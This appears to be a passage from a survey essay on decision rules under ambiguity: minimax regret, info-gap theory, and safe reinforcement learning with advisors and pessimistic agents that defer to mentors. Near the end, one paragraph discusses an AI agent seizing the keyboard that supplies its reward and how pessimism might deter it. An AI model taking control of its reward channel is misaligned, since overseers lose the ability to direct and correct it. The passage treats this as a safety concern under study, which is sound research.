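Without the data from earlier years, the hospital would have only the two ranges, 0.3 to 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.9. Under minimax regret, it would give the new treatment to 60% of patients, with a largest regret of 0.24, compared with 0.4 if everyone must get the same treatment. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) shows that with records of this kind, the largest regret under minimax regret never exceeds one quarter if the planner can split patients between the treatments, or one half if all must get the same one.

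Splitting can also produce the missing evidence. If the hospital assigns the two treatments by lot, the split works as a randomised trial, and the hospital can soon give everyone the better treatment.

### When the limits are only estimates

A planner usually has to estimate the limits of the range from a sample, and maxmin is poorly suited to this. In *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2025) prove that, in a broad class of problems, keeping the status quo whatever the data show is optimal under maxmin. Suppose the planner decides in advance how to respond to each possible trial result. In some possible world, the new treatment is worse than the old one but looks good in the trial by luck. Any plan that sometimes adopts it does worse in that world than a plan that never does, so under maxmin the planner might as well not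 run the trial. An infra-Bayesian agent with all these worlds inside one law could ignore the trial for the same reason, but putting them in separate laws could make the trial worth using.

Minimax regret uses the data, but how it does so depends on the size of the ambiguity relative to the sampling error. *Statistical Decisions and Partial Identification* (Qiu and Stoye, 2026) describes a planner who estimates a treatment's effect on the people in a trial, with a standard error σ. The effect in the target population may be up to *k* higher or lower than the effect in the trial. If *k* is at most σ√(π/2), or about 1.25σ, the planner should adopt the treatment whenever the estimate is positive, as if there were no ambiguity. If *k* is larger, the planner has to randomise for some results.

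Suppose σ is 2 percentage points. If *k* is 2 and the estimate is +1, the estimated limits are −1 and +3, yet the planner gives everyone the new treatment. If *k* is 6, one optimal rule gives it to nobody when the estimate is below about −6 and to everyone when it is above about +6. In between, the share treated rises in a straight line, so the planner treats 75% of people when the estimate is +3.

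The threshold comes from the mistakes that a planner makes by simply following the sign of the estimate. If the true effect in the trial is μ, the effect on the intended patients may be as high as μ + *k*. The planner rejects the treatment with probability Φ(−μ/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so the regret is

(μ + *k*) × Φ(−μ/σ)

When *k* is small, the regret from following the sign is largest at a positive μ. The trial usually leads to the right decision there, so a weaker response would only cause more mistakes. A weaker response helps when *k* is large, because the largest regret is then at a negative μ, where the trial usually leads to the wrong decision. With *k* at 6, randomising reduces the largest regret from about 3.5 points to 3.

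Opocher's *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) surveys this work and traces the result to Jörg Stoye, who proved a version of it in 2012. In Stoye's version, effects can't exceed a fixed size. If the ambiguity is so large that no trial result could settle whether the treatment helps, the planner ignores the data and tosses a fair coin. Kohei Yata extended the theory to planners with several estimates, such as trials of one policy in different countries. Montiel Olea and colleagues show that in a case like this, the planner can rely on the most similar country alone and randomise when countries may differ a lot.

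With a very large sample, only the ambiguity matters. In that case, Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2026), in *Local Asymptotics for Treatment Choice with Partial Identification*, recommend putting the estimated limits into the hospital's formula for known limits, (*U* − *a*)/(*U* − *L*).

Someone still has to choose *k*. Qiu and Stoye apply their rule to a Colombian programme that subsidised college for students who met conditions on ability and family wealth. They ask whether the government should raise the required ability score by 38 points. They estimate that this would lose about $6,359 per affected student, but their data cover only students near the existing limits. To extend the estimate to other students, they must assume how quickly the benefit of a subsidy can change with ability. Under the slowest of three assumed rates, the government should never raise the score. At twice that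 rate, it should raise the score with probability 0.11, and at three times that rate, with probability 0.24. They admit that the rates are ad hoc.

### Options that nobody takes

Under minimax regret, unlike maxmin or expected utility, adding an option can reverse the choice between two others, because regret compares each option with the best one available. Suppose the hospital must give all its patients the same treatment, and the new one has a success rate of either 0.3 or 0.9. Then a third drug becomes available that works well exactly when the new treatment works badly.

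| Treatment | Success rate if the new one works badly | Success rate if it works well | Largest regret before the third drug | Largest regret after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| New | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Third drug | 0.8 | 0.1 | – | 0.8 |

Before the third drug arrives, minimax regret picks the new treatment. Afterwards it picks the old one, although no patient takes the third drug and its arrival provides no information about the other two. If the new treatment works well, the success rate falls from 0.9 to 0.5. *Treatment Choice in Heterogeneous Populations Using Experiments without Covariate Data* (2013) argues more generally that, under ambiguity, a larger set of options may lead to a worse result.

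A defender could reply that regret is meant to measure the loss from ignorance. The third drug does increase that loss, since a planner who knew that the new treatment worked badly could now achieve 0.8 instead of 0.5. This justifies reporting the higher figure to research funders, but it is a poor reason to change the treatment, because the third drug doesn't change what patients get from either the old treatment or the new one. For an AI agent the problem is also practical, since anyone who can add options to its list can steer its choice with options it would reject.

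Researchers who use regret must also choose what to compare a policy with. Opocher notes that some compare it with the best policy of any kind, and others only with the best policy in a permitted class, such as simple rules for who qualifies. The same policy can have large regret by the first standard and none by the second.

The choice under minimax regret can also depend on the scale used to measure outcomes. Zambrano (2025), in *Inequality Sensitive Optimal Treatment Assignment*, compares two policies by the geometric mean of people's incomes. The first achieves 4.93 in a good state of the world and 2 in a bad one, while the second achieves 6.21 and 1. The largest regret is 1.28 for the first policy and 1 for the second, so minimax regret picks the second. If the planner uses logarithms instead, the largest regrets are about 0.23 and 0.69, and minimax regret picks the first. Maxmin picks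 the first policy on both scales. A Bayesian's choice can change with the scale too, so this is only an objection for someone who has no reason to prefer one scale to another.

### A single patient and a coin

A hospital with thousands of patients can give two thirds of them the new treatment, but a surgeon with one patient has to choose a single treatment. If the surgeon picks either treatment with certainty, the largest regret is at least 0.2. The surgeon could instead use a random device that picks the new treatment with probability two thirds. This is mathematically equivalent to splitting a population, so the largest expected regret is again 0.133.

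The equivalence holds only before the draw. Manski argues for splitting because it diversifies, but the device commits entirely to one treatment chosen at random. Once it has picked the old treatment, the patient faces a possible shortfall of 0.4, just as under maxmin. Opocher finds it hard to imagine a policymaker choosing a whole population's treatment by lot, and reports that such rules are very rarely used in practice, although theorists have proved them optimal in many settings.

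If the surgeon won't randomise, minimax regret picks the new treatment when *U* − *a* is greater than *a* − *L*, that is, when the midpoint of the range is above *a*. *Orthogonal Policy Learning with Ordinal Outcomes* (2026) derives a midpoint rule of this kind for policies that treat either all or none of the patients of each type. The midpoint here is 0.6, so the patient gets the new treatment. The Bayesian with the uniform prior makes the same choice, because the average of that prior is the midpoint.

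For a single indivisible choice between a known option and an uncertain one, minimax regret, which is meant to avoid priors, therefore gives the same answer as one particular prior. The limits of the range still need support, as does the cap on the chance of ruin. If the lower limit were 0.05 instead of 0.3, the midpoint would be 0.475 and the patient would get the old treatment.

### Several rules, and several answers from one rule

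Under partial identification, a planner can't narrow the choice by discarding rules that are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that no such rules exist in their setting. Even a planner who adopts the treatment only when the estimate is negative does better than others in some possible world.

Minimax regret doesn't always determine which rule to use either, because infinitely many rules minimise the largest regret when the ambiguity is large enough. With *k* = 6 and σ = 2, the straight-line rule gives the new treatment to everyone if the estimate is +6, while another optimal rule, which follows a smooth curve, gives it to about 92% of people. Montiel Olea and colleagues suggest the straight-line rule because, among a natural class of optimal rules, it randomises for the narrowest range of results.

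Kitagawa, Lee and Qiu (2023), in *Treatment Choice, Mean Square Regret and Partial Identification*, use the average of squared regret, which penalises rules whose results depend heavily on the luck of the sample. Their optimal rule always splits the population, even when the ambiguity is tiny. If *t* is the estimate divided by its standard error, the share that gets the new treatment is

1/(1 + exp(−2*ct*))

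The number *c* is about 1.23 without ambiguity and lower with it. If the estimate is one standard error above zero, the planner treats 92% of people when there is no ambiguity and 73% when *c* is 0.5. If the planner knows the limits exactly, as the hospital did, squaring the regret doesn't change the split, because the two sides of the hospital's equation are still equal at the same share.

A planner could also look for a policy that is good enough over a wide range of errors, instead of minimising anything. Manski accepts that none of these criteria is uniquely correct, and describes the choices they lead to as reasonable, not optimal. Sarvet and Stensrud note that minimising regret departs from classical decision theory, which maximises expected utility. Choosing minimax regret is therefore a judgement about which mistakes matter, which the planner can't settle using the data.

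### An agent that may face a trap

Minimax regret needs a list of possible worlds, each specifying what every option would yield. A law that lets Murphy react to the agent doesn't supply such a list, but many of the ambiguities that trouble a maxmin agent concern a fixed unknown number, such as the value of Alice's distant charity. If that value lies between 0.2 and 0.9 and the local charity is worth 0.5, Alice minimizes her largest regret by giving about 57% of her money to the distant charity. Her largest regret is then about 0.17, compared with 0.4 under maxmin, and she can follow this policy for life without seeing the results.

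The rule also makes an agent more willing to use the machine that may break. The safe machine yields 0.85, and the risky one is worth between 0.8 and 1, depending on its chance of breaking. The agent switches on the risky machine with probability 0.75 under the formula and with certainty under the midpoint rule. If the true chance of breaking is low, this removes most or all of the loss from residual pessimism.

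The same formula can lead to reckless choices. Suppose an untried action might either yield 1 forever or ruin everything, and the chance of ruin could be anything from 0 to 1. Under the formula, the agent tries the action with probability 0.15. This reduces the largest regret only from 0.15 to 0.1275, and if the action is certain to cause ruin, the agent has a 15% chance of destroying itself. The agent must draw only once and keep to the result. If it draws again in every round, it has an 80% chance of trying the action within ten rounds. Even with a single draw for each action, an agent that meets twenty such actions has a 96% chance of trying at least one.

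The midpoint rule is safer here. The midpoint of the untried action's range is 0.5, well below 0.85, so the agent avoids that action. It would do the same if its designers had given equal weight to every possible probability of ruin.

Splitting can help with a trap only if the harm is limited to the part that takes the risk. The formula assumes that treating a fraction of a population has that fraction of the effect. For the town with the algae, leaving the lake alone is worth 0.7 and releasing the microbe is worth between 0 and 0.8, so the formula gives a share of one eighth. But a microbe released in an eighth of the lake will spread to the rest. A country with eighty separate lakes could release it in ten of them and see whether the fish survive. The town has only one lake, and under the midpoint rule it should live with the algae, because the midpoint of 0.4 is less than 0.7.

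## Info-gap theory: how wrong can the model be?

Minimax regret needs limits on what each option might yield, but a planner often has only a best estimate and no idea how far off it could be. Yakov Ben-Haim, an engineer at the Technion, developed info-gap theory for this situation. An info-gap is the difference between what people know and what they would need to know to decide reliably. The planner first decides what result would be good enough, then picks the option that can tolerate the largest error in the estimate and still achieve that result.

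### An estimate, an error and a requirement

An analysis in *Info-Gap Economics* (Ben-Haim, 2008) starts with a model that gives the reward *r*(*a*, *u*) of each option *a* for any value of an unknown quantity *u*. The planner has a best estimate of *u*. The set *U*(*h*) contains every value within an error *h* of that estimate. *U*(0) therefore contains only the estimate, and the set grows with *h*, usually without limit. The planner also sets a requirement *c*, the lowest acceptable reward.

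The robustness of an option is the largest error at which it is still certain to meet the requirement:

robustness of *a* = largest *h* for which min over *u* in *U*(*h*) of *r*(*a*, *u*) ≥ *c*

If an option would miss the requirement even with no error, its robustness is zero. Ben-Haim calls picking the option with the greatest robustness "robust satisficing".

Errors can also be welcome. The opportuneness of an option is the smallest error that would make some hoped-for reward *w* possible:

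opportuneness of *a* = smallest *h* for which max over *u* in *U*(*h*) of *r*(*a*, *u*) ≥ *w*

A lower figure is better here, because a smaller surprise is enough. In *Lecture Notes on Robust-Satisficing Behavior* (2020), Ben-Haim calls choosing by this measure "opportune windfalling".

Suppose option A has an estimated reward of 0.7, and its worst case falls by 0.1 for each unit of error. Option B has an estimated reward of 0.9, but its worst case falls by 0.3 per unit.

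| Requirement | Robustness of A | Robustness of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 1.5 | 1.17 | A |
| 0.6 | 1 | 1 | Either |
| 0.65 | 0.5 | 0.83 | B |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0.5 | B |

The two lines cross at an error of 1 and a reward of 0.6 when worst cases are plotted against error. Ben-Haim proves that straight lines like these cross at a positive error exactly when the option with the better estimate is also more sensitive to error. The less sensitive option then tolerates more error if the required reward is below the crossing point, and the option with the better estimate tolerates more if it is above.

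If the best cases rise as fast as the worst cases fall, a reward of 0.95 becomes possible at an error of 0.17 with B, but only at 2.5 with A. For a planner who needs 0.55 and hopes for 0.95, robustness therefore favours A and opportuneness favours B. Ben-Haim expects people who work on safety to give priority to robustness, and suggests using opportuneness to choose between options that are about equally robust.

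*Robust detection of exotic infectious diseases in animal herds* (Troffaes and Gosling, 2011) applies the method to customs officials who must decide how many animals to test in an imported herd of 250. The officials don't know the infection rate and start by assuming it is zero. Tests become more expensive as their number grows, and an undetected infection costs 10 million. If the officials accept an expected loss of up to 1 million, they should test four animals, which keeps them within that limit for any infection rate up to about 0.04%. If they accept up to 3 million, they should test ten, which keeps them within the limit for rates up to about 0.15%. Accepting a larger loss leads to more testing because it lets them prepare for a higher infection rate.

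### The case for good enough

The economist Herbert Simon introduced the word "satisficing" for settling on an outcome that is good enough. He thought people should satisfice because they lack the time and mental capacity to find the best outcome. Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2010) argue in *What Makes a Good Decision?* that even an ideal reasoner should satisfice when nobody can sensibly assign probabilities, because no amount of thought can supply the missing information.

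Schwartz and colleagues describe a student who wants to study field biology and is choosing between Brown, which has three biologists in the field, and Swarthmore, which has one. If one biologist leaves, the student can still study the subject at Brown but not at Swarthmore. The student can see this, they argue, without estimating how likely anyone is to leave. Similarly, an investor who needs $1 million at retirement should look for the strategy that reaches that amount under the widest range of conditions, which may not be the one with the highest expected return.

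Info-gap's main advantage over maxmin is that the planner doesn't have to fix the size of the error in advance. A maxmin planner who allows for an error of up to 0.5 picks B, whose worst case is 0.75 against A's 0.65. But one who allows for an error of up to 1.5 picks A, whose worst case is 0.55 against B's 0.45. Ben-Haim considers the largest possible error one of the least reliable things a planner can estimate, since someone who is unsure what is typical knows even less about extremes. A requirement can be easier to specify, for example when a regulator has set a limit on failures or a firm needs to break even.

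Greater robustness can also mean a better chance of success. Suppose the same unknown error *e*, which can't be negative, reduces both rewards, so that A yields 0.7 − 0.1*e* and B yields 0.9 − 0.3*e*. If the reward must be at least 0.55, both options succeed when *e* is at most 1.17, only A succeeds when *e* is between 1.17 and 1.5, and neither succeeds when *e* is larger. A is therefore at least as likely to succeed as B, whatever the probability distribution of *e*. Ben-Haim calls such results proxy theorems, because robustness serves as a proxy for the unknown probability of success.

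This is the best argument for the rule, but it depends on how the errors of different options are related. Suppose A and B have separate errors, with A's equally likely to be anything from 0 to 3 and B's never above 1. Then A meets the requirement of 0.55 half the time and B always meets it, although A still has the higher calculated robustness. One of Ben-Haim's theorems covers options with different sources of error, but the planner must scale the errors correctly, which takes some knowledge of how much each option tends to vary.

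In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2021) ask whether robust satisficing seems plausible only because people have probabilities in mind without saying so. They discuss Robust Decision-Making, a related method from the research organisation RAND, but the question applies to the student too. Three biologists seem safer than one because it is unlikely that all three will leave. If the student heard that Brown might close its department, the number of biologists would no longer be reassuring.

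The rule also ignores how badly an option fails. With a requirement of 0.75 it favours B, but at an error of 3, B's worst case is 0 while A's is 0.4. Choosing B makes sense only for someone who considers all rewards below 0.75 about equally bad.

### Is it maxmin under another name?

The theory's most persistent critic is Moshe Sniedovich, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne. In *A classical decision theoretic perspective on worst-case analysis* (2011), he proves that the robustness formula is itself a maxmin problem. In the proof, the planner names an error size, and an adversary then picks any error up to that size. The planner scores the size they named if the option still meets the requirement, and minus infinity if it doesn't. For option A with a requirement of 0.55, the planner can safely name 1.5, but at 1.6 the adversary can push A's reward down to 0.54. The highest score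 the planner can guarantee is therefore 1.5, which is A's robustness.

In an FAQ, Ben-Haim (2010) replies that the two rules can lead to different choices from the same information. Suppose the planner knows the error could be as large as 2. The worst cases are then 0.5 for A and 0.3 for B, so a maxmin planner picks A. A planner who requires 0.75 picks B, because B meets that requirement for errors up to 0.5 and A never meets it. Ben-Haim concedes that an observer could always describe this planner as a maxmin planner who believes the error is at most 0.5. But a planner who believes the error could reach 2 can't adopt a different belief just to make the worst case acceptable.

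Troffaes and Gosling show that maxmin and info-gap planners make the same choice when the maxmin planner allows for errors up to the size at which the best available worst case equals the requirement. This holds provided that allowing for larger errors would lower the best worst case. The matching error size is 0.5 for a requirement of 0.75 and 1.5 for a requirement of 0.55, which is why maxmin reproduced both choices above.

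When these conditions fail, either rule can give a poor answer. Suppose one option guarantees 0.9 up to an error of 1 and 0.3 beyond it, while another guarantees 0.8 up to an error of 1 and 0.2 beyond it. With a requirement of 0.5, both have a robustness of 1, so an info-gap planner is indifferent, although the first option has the better guarantee at every error size. Suppose instead that one option guarantees 0.8 only up to an error of 1, while another guarantees 0.8 up to an error of 2. A maxmin planner who allows for errors up to 1 is indifferent, while an info-gap planner who requires 0.8 sensibly picks the second.

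Sniedovich is right about the mathematics, but the payoff in his maxmin game is the size of the error, whereas an ordinary maxmin planner cares about the reward. Wintle and colleagues, whom Sniedovich quotes in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2011), describe info-gap as a generalisation of maxmin that finds the worst case at each of many error sizes, which seems fair. A maxmin planner picks the plan with the best worst-case reward for a given error size, while an info-gap planner sets a required reward and picks the plan that can tolerate the largest error and still achieve it.

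An infra-Bayesian agent could avoid fixing a requirement or a cap on the error if its designers gave each error size its own law and prior weight. If the average error size under these weights is *m*, the agent values A at 0.7 − 0.1*m* and B at 0.9 − 0.3*m*, so it picks A when *m* is above 1. But the designers then need the weights, which info-gap theory is supposed to do without.

### Searching around a guess

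Sniedovich's criticism of the estimate matters more than the dispute over the name. In *A bird's view of info-gap decision theory*, Sniedovich (2010) equates robustness with an older measure, the radius of stability, which is how far conditions can move from a given point before something fails. He argues that this measure is inherently local. If the uncertainty is severe, the estimate may be little more than a guess, and the truth may lie far outside the area the planner has checked around it.

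Suppose the unknown quantity lies between −100 and 100, and the best guess is 0. One option meets the requirement only from −2 to 2, and another meets it from −1 to 100. The first has a robustness of 2 and the second 1, so the info-gap planner picks the first, even though it works over 2% of the range and the second works over about half. Reviewing an article by Schwartz and colleagues in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2010), Sniedovich objects that the formal rule therefore doesn't find the option that works under the widest range of conditions, which is what Schwartz and colleagues recommend in words.

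Ben-Haim answers this in *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed* (2012). He argues that every theory of robustness must start from a model, and that the nested sets can grow to cover errors of any size. The greater an option's robustness, the further from the estimate the planner can be confident in it. This is a good answer when some option has very large robustness. If one option in the example tolerated an error of 90, it would hardly matter that the guess was poor. But robustness measures only the distance from the estimate to the nearest failure in any direction, so it doesn't reflect that the second option works all the way from 2 to 100.

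The planner must also decide whether a given robustness is large. This is partly a factual judgement, though Ben-Haim calls it a value judgement. Robustness to an error of 2 is large if similar estimates are usually off by 0.1, and small if they are usually off by 50. A planner who has no idea how wrong the estimate could be can't tell which.

Hayes, Barry and colleagues (2013), in *Severe uncertainty and info-gap decision theory*, reviewed the theory for ecologists, who had used it to plan for endangered species. They advise ecologists to weigh its strengths and weaknesses rather than use it by default. In a passage that Sniedovich quotes in *Info-gap decision theory and the small applied world of environmental decision-making*, they object that users make ad hoc judgements of plausibility, although the theory assumes uncertainty without known bounds.

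More recent work still relies on an estimate. Ben-Haim (2025), in *Info-Gap Theory*, a lecture at the University of Denver, still recommends the approach for what he calls the innovation dilemma, a choice between a familiar policy and a more promising but less understood one. *Decision-Theoretic Robustness for Network Models* (2026) uses a different method and acknowledges a similar limit, that its guarantees cover small departures from a model but not a grossly wrong one.

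*Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026) uses a related measure that accounts for how badly an option fails. It is the smallest number *k* such that the violation of a requirement never exceeds *k* times a distance-like score. We can apply it to A and B with a requirement of 0.65, using the size of the error as the score and assuming that rewards can't fall below 0. B's worst case reaches 0 at an error of 3, so its *k* is 0.65/3, or about 0.22. A's worst case doesn't reach 0 until the error is 7, so its *k* is about 0.09. A is better by this measure, although B is more robust in Ben-Haim's sense. The measure covers errors of every size, but the planner still needs an estimate to measure them from.

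### One irreversible choice

The choice between the safe machine, worth 0.85 a round, and the risky one that may break everything is an innovation dilemma in which trying the new option could be irreversible. Suppose engineers estimate a 5% chance of a breakdown but can't say how wrong that estimate might be. The risky machine's estimated value is then 0.95.

If the agent requires an expected reward of 0.8, the safe machine meets the requirement however wrong the engineers are, and the risky one meets it only if its chance of breaking is at most 20%, so the agent picks the safe machine. If the agent requires 0.9, the safe machine is certain to fall short, but the risky one meets the requirement if its chance of breaking is at most 10%, so the agent picks the risky machine.

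The engineers' estimate of the chance of breaking has very little influence on this choice. An agent that requires 0.84 stays with the safe machine even if the estimate is 0.1%, and one that requires 0.86 switches on the risky machine even if the estimate is 13%. If the designers have no particular reason for either requirement, they have replaced an arbitrary cap on the chance of ruin with an arbitrary standard of success. An agent satisfied with 0.85 also has no reason to look for anything better, so it may remain as ignorant of the risky machine as a maxmin agent would.

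Some requirements do have a basis. For the town whose algae are slowly poisoning it, leaving the lake alone is worth 0.2, and releasing the microbe is worth 0.8, or 0 if it kills the fish. Suppose the town can't survive on an expected reward below 0.5, and biologists estimate a 10% chance that the fish will die. Releasing the microbe then has an expected reward of 0.72, which stays at or above 0.5 unless the chance is above 37.5%. Leaving the lake alone is certain to fall short of 0.5. An info-gap planner therefore releases the microbe, which is the right choice if doing nothing is also fatal, whereas a maxmin planner would leave the lake alone.

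But if the town could live on 0.2 but not on 0, meeting the same requirement would mean risking its survival for a better life. The planner could add a second requirement, that the chance of losing everything be at most 1%. Ben-Haim's theory allows several requirements at once, but here neither option meets both. The town would have to give up one of them, and info-gap theory can't determine which.

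How distance is measured can also determine the choice. Suppose an agent requires 0.8 and must switch on one of two machines, either of which could permanently break everything.

| | Machine X | Machine Y |
|---|---|---|
| Reward per round if nothing breaks | 0.9 | 1 |
| Estimated chance of breaking | 1% | 5% |
| Highest chance that meets the requirement | 11% | 20% |
| Tolerable error in percentage points | 10 | 15 |
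| Tolerable error as a multiple of the estimate | 11 times | 4 times |

For the same facts and requirement, Y is more robust if the planner measures error in percentage points, but X is more robust if the planner measures it as a multiple of the estimate. To choose between the measures, the planner needs to know whether engineers who estimate small chances tend to be wrong by a few percentage points or by a large factor.

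An info-gap planner therefore replaces the missing probability with a requirement, an estimate and a measure of distance. When choices recur, the planner can correct the last two by seeing how far off earlier estimates were. Ben-Haim also cites evidence that robust strategies are common among foraging animals and in financial markets, where competition eliminates those who bet badly. This is some evidence that the strategies work for repeated bets, but not that they work for an irreversible choice nobody has faced before.

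For such a choice, robustness may be most useful for deciding what to investigate. With a requirement of 0.8, the engineers only have to find out whether the risky machine's chance of breaking could be above 20%, and tests on similar machines may be enough to answer that.

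## Replacing trial and error with help and safe starting points

An agent that may not test a risky machine itself can learn about it from a person who already knows the answer, or it can start from a few actions it knows to be harmless and gradually add others. Researchers have developed algorithms with proofs for the first approach, and Kosoy has sketched the second. Both replace the assumption that mistakes can be repaired with an assumption about what the person or the agent knows at the start.

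### An advisor who never enters a trap

In delegative reinforcement learning, the agent can hand any decision to an advisor, who acts in its place while it watches. Kosoy requires that the advisor never enter a trap and that, in every situation, the advisor have more than some fixed chance, ε, of taking an action that is best in the long run. An advisor who meets both requirements can still perform badly. For example, an advisor who pulls arms at random qualifies in a bandit problem, where there are no traps.

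In the heaven and hell example, the agent lets the advisor press first. If the advisor presses A, the agent can infer that A leads to heaven, and it loses nothing by learning this.

The agent takes longer to learn about the machine that may break. That machine is worth using if its chance of breaking is below 15%. Suppose ε is 0.1. If the machine is worth using, the chance that the advisor leaves it off 44 times in a row is less than 1%, so after 44 refusals the agent can be fairly sure that the machine isn't worth using. Meanwhile, the agent has earned 0.85 a round from the safe machine.

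The algorithm starts with a list of *N* hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the advisor. It draws one at random according to its beliefs, as posterior sampling does, and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a fixed number of rounds. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take the same action under every hypothesis still on the list. If so, the action is safe whichever hypothesis is true, and the algorithm takes it. Otherwise it delegates to the advisor, whose choice helps it tell the hypotheses apart.

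The agent also deletes any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold, so that it doesn't keep asking for help because of hypotheses that are almost certainly false. The risk is that it deletes the true one. With ten hypotheses, ε at 0.1 and a threshold of 1%, the proof allows up to a 9% chance of this error and roughly 6,000 delegations on average over the agent's life. A lower threshold makes the error less likely but allows more delegations.

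Kosoy proved that, with suitable settings, regret shrinks at least as fast as (1 − γ)^(1/4), while the number of delegations grows only as 1/(1 − γ)^(1/4). If the agent's effective lifetime is 10,000 times longer, the bound on its regret falls to a tenth and it needs about ten times as many delegations, so it delegates about a thousandth as often. Regret is measured against the best possible policy, not the advisor's, so a long-lived agent can far outperform a mediocre advisor.

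The bound also grows as *N* to the power 1.5. With a thousand hypotheses, it guarantees nothing until the effective lifetime reaches about 10^18 rounds, leaving other factors aside. The theorem covers only finite numbers of hypotheses, states and actions, and the true hypothesis must be among those the agent considers. The agent trusts its advisor completely. If the advisor sometimes takes an action whose harm shows only years later, the agent will count that action as safe and may copy it.

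### A pessimist with a mentor

A list of a thousand hypotheses is small compared with what Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, allow. Their agent can consider every computable environment. It ranks these models by their current probability and takes them from the top until their combined probability exceeds a number β. If *M* is the resulting set, and V(π, ν) is the value of policy π from now on under model ν, the agent's rule is:

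choose π to maximise min over ν in *M* of V(π, ν)

Suppose the agent gives 90% probability to a model in which the risky machine never breaks, 7% to one in which it breaks with probability 0.1, and 3% to one in which it is certain to break. If β is 0.95, the agent considers only the first two models, which together have 97% probability. The risky machine's worst case is then 0.9, and the agent switches it on. If β is 0.98, the agent also considers the third model, so the worst case falls to 0 and the agent stays with the safe machine.

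This is maxmin over a set of models that changes with the evidence. Models that predict badly lose probability and drop out, and the remaining ones come to predict correctly what happens under the agent's own policy. They may still be wrong about what would happen if the agent acted differently, so it also needs a mentor.

At each step, the agent can defer to the mentor, who then acts in its place. The agent draws a model and a mentor policy from its beliefs and calculates the policy's value in that model. It defers if this value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive amount. Suppose this amount is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 2. An agent that can guarantee itself 0.85 and draws a mentor policy with a value of 1 then defers with a probability of 7.5%. The agent also defers whenever its own worst-case value is 0.

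Cohen and Hutter proved that, with probability 1, the agent's value eventually exceeds the mentor's or comes arbitrarily close to it, while the agent's chance of deferring goes to zero. They give no rate for either. The comparison also starts from the agent's current situation, so an agent that had broken both machines would still satisfy the guarantee, because a mentor who inherited two broken machines could do no better.

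Protection against ruin comes from a separate theorem about unprecedented events. Take any event *E* that has never happened, such as the death of all the fish in a lake. For the true model of the world, there is a twin that makes the same predictions until *E* happens and then gives a reward of 0 forever. Until *E* happens, no observation can favour one over the other, so the twin keeps a fixed share, *c*, of the true model's probability. If β is high enough, the twin always stays in the set, and the worst case of causing *E* is always 0. The agent therefore does something else or asks the mentor. If *w* is the true model's prior weight, then

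probability that the agent itself is ever the first to cause *E* ≤ (1 − β)/(*c* × *w*)

With *w* at 1% and *c* at one in a thousand, β has to be 0.9999999 to keep this probability below 1%. Designers can lower the required β by first letting the mentor act alone for a while, which raises the weight of the true model.

The twin works the same way as the threat of hell in a dogmatic prior, but here the threat is useful because designers don't have to list the disasters they fear. They only need a class of models rich enough to contain a twin for each one. But the theorem applies equally to disasters and welcome novelties. The caution that keeps an agent from being the first to poison the lake may also keep it from being the first to clear the lake of algae, unless the mentor does so first.

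Cohen and Hutter found that an agent doesn't simply imitate its mentor, however pessimistic it is. In their example, a mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 and another worth 0.5. For any β, the agent eventually chooses the better action noticeably more than half the time. They expect larger gains over human mentors because people often miss patterns that the evidence makes 99% certain, but this argument is informal.

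They argue just as informally that pessimism could stop an agent from seizing control of its reward. Suppose a person types the agent's reward at a keyboard. In one model, the reward is whatever number somebody types. In another, it is how satisfied the person is. A Bayesian agent might take over the keyboard to find out which model is right. The pessimistic agent evaluates that move using the second model, which predicts very little reward, so it leaves the keyboard alone.

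No real computer could run this agent with a rich class of models. Cohen and Hutter offer it as an ideal for practical methods to approximate.

### Carrying safety knowledge between situations

A real agent hardly ever meets exactly the same situation twice, so it needs some way to apply one answer from a mentor to many cases. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, assume that safety changes gradually. If *s* and *s'* are two situations, then copying in *s* what the mentor would do in *s'* changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most *L* times the distance between them:

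|safety of the mentor's action for *s*, in *s* − safety of the mentor's action for *s'*, in *s*| ≤ *L* × distance from *s* to *s'*

Local generalization is the assumption that advice for one case is probably safe in a very similar case. For example, a doctor's advice about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray is probably safe for a 3.1 mm spot in the same place. If some danger begins abruptly at 3 mm, the assumption fails when spots are compared by size alone, and these two have to count as very different.

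The agent's score is its chance of avoiding catastrophe in every round, calculated by multiplying its chances for each round. It never sees these chances and learns only by asking the mentor.

Local generalization isn't enough. Plaut and colleagues proved that an agent that asks for help in a vanishing share of rounds can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if its mentor never would. Suppose situations are points on a line from 0 to 1, divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section one of two actions is right, and an answer about one section tells the agent nothing about the others. With *L* at 1, each wrong action adds at most a 1 in 20,000 chance of catastrophe, and 1 in 40,000 on average. But an agent that asks 1,000 times in a million rounds has to guess in at least 9,000 sections, so it acts wrongly in about 45% of rounds. Its probability of avoiding catastrophe is roughly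 1 in 77,000.

Learning becomes possible if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough for ordinary prediction algorithms to learn. That first paper gave one algorithm for this case but left open whether an agent could also earn high rewards where some actions are irreversible. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) showed that it can. The proof starts with an algorithm for an easy problem and adapts it, in three steps, to successively harder problems. The table shows these steps over 100 million rounds for situations that differ in only one dimension, ignoring constants and logarithms.

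| Problem | What the agent does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the mentor's action, seeing the answer every round | Runs a standard prediction algorithm | A few errors |
| The same, seeing the answer only after asking | Asks at random in 1% of rounds | About 100 errors |
| Avoid catastrophe | Also asks in unfamiliar situations | About 0.01 of added risk in total |
| Earn reward where harm can be permanent | Runs the same algorithm | About 0.01 of reward lost per round |

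In the first step, the agent learns only from the rounds in which it asks. Since it asks in one round in a hundred, it may make about a hundred times as many errors before it learns the mentor's policy.

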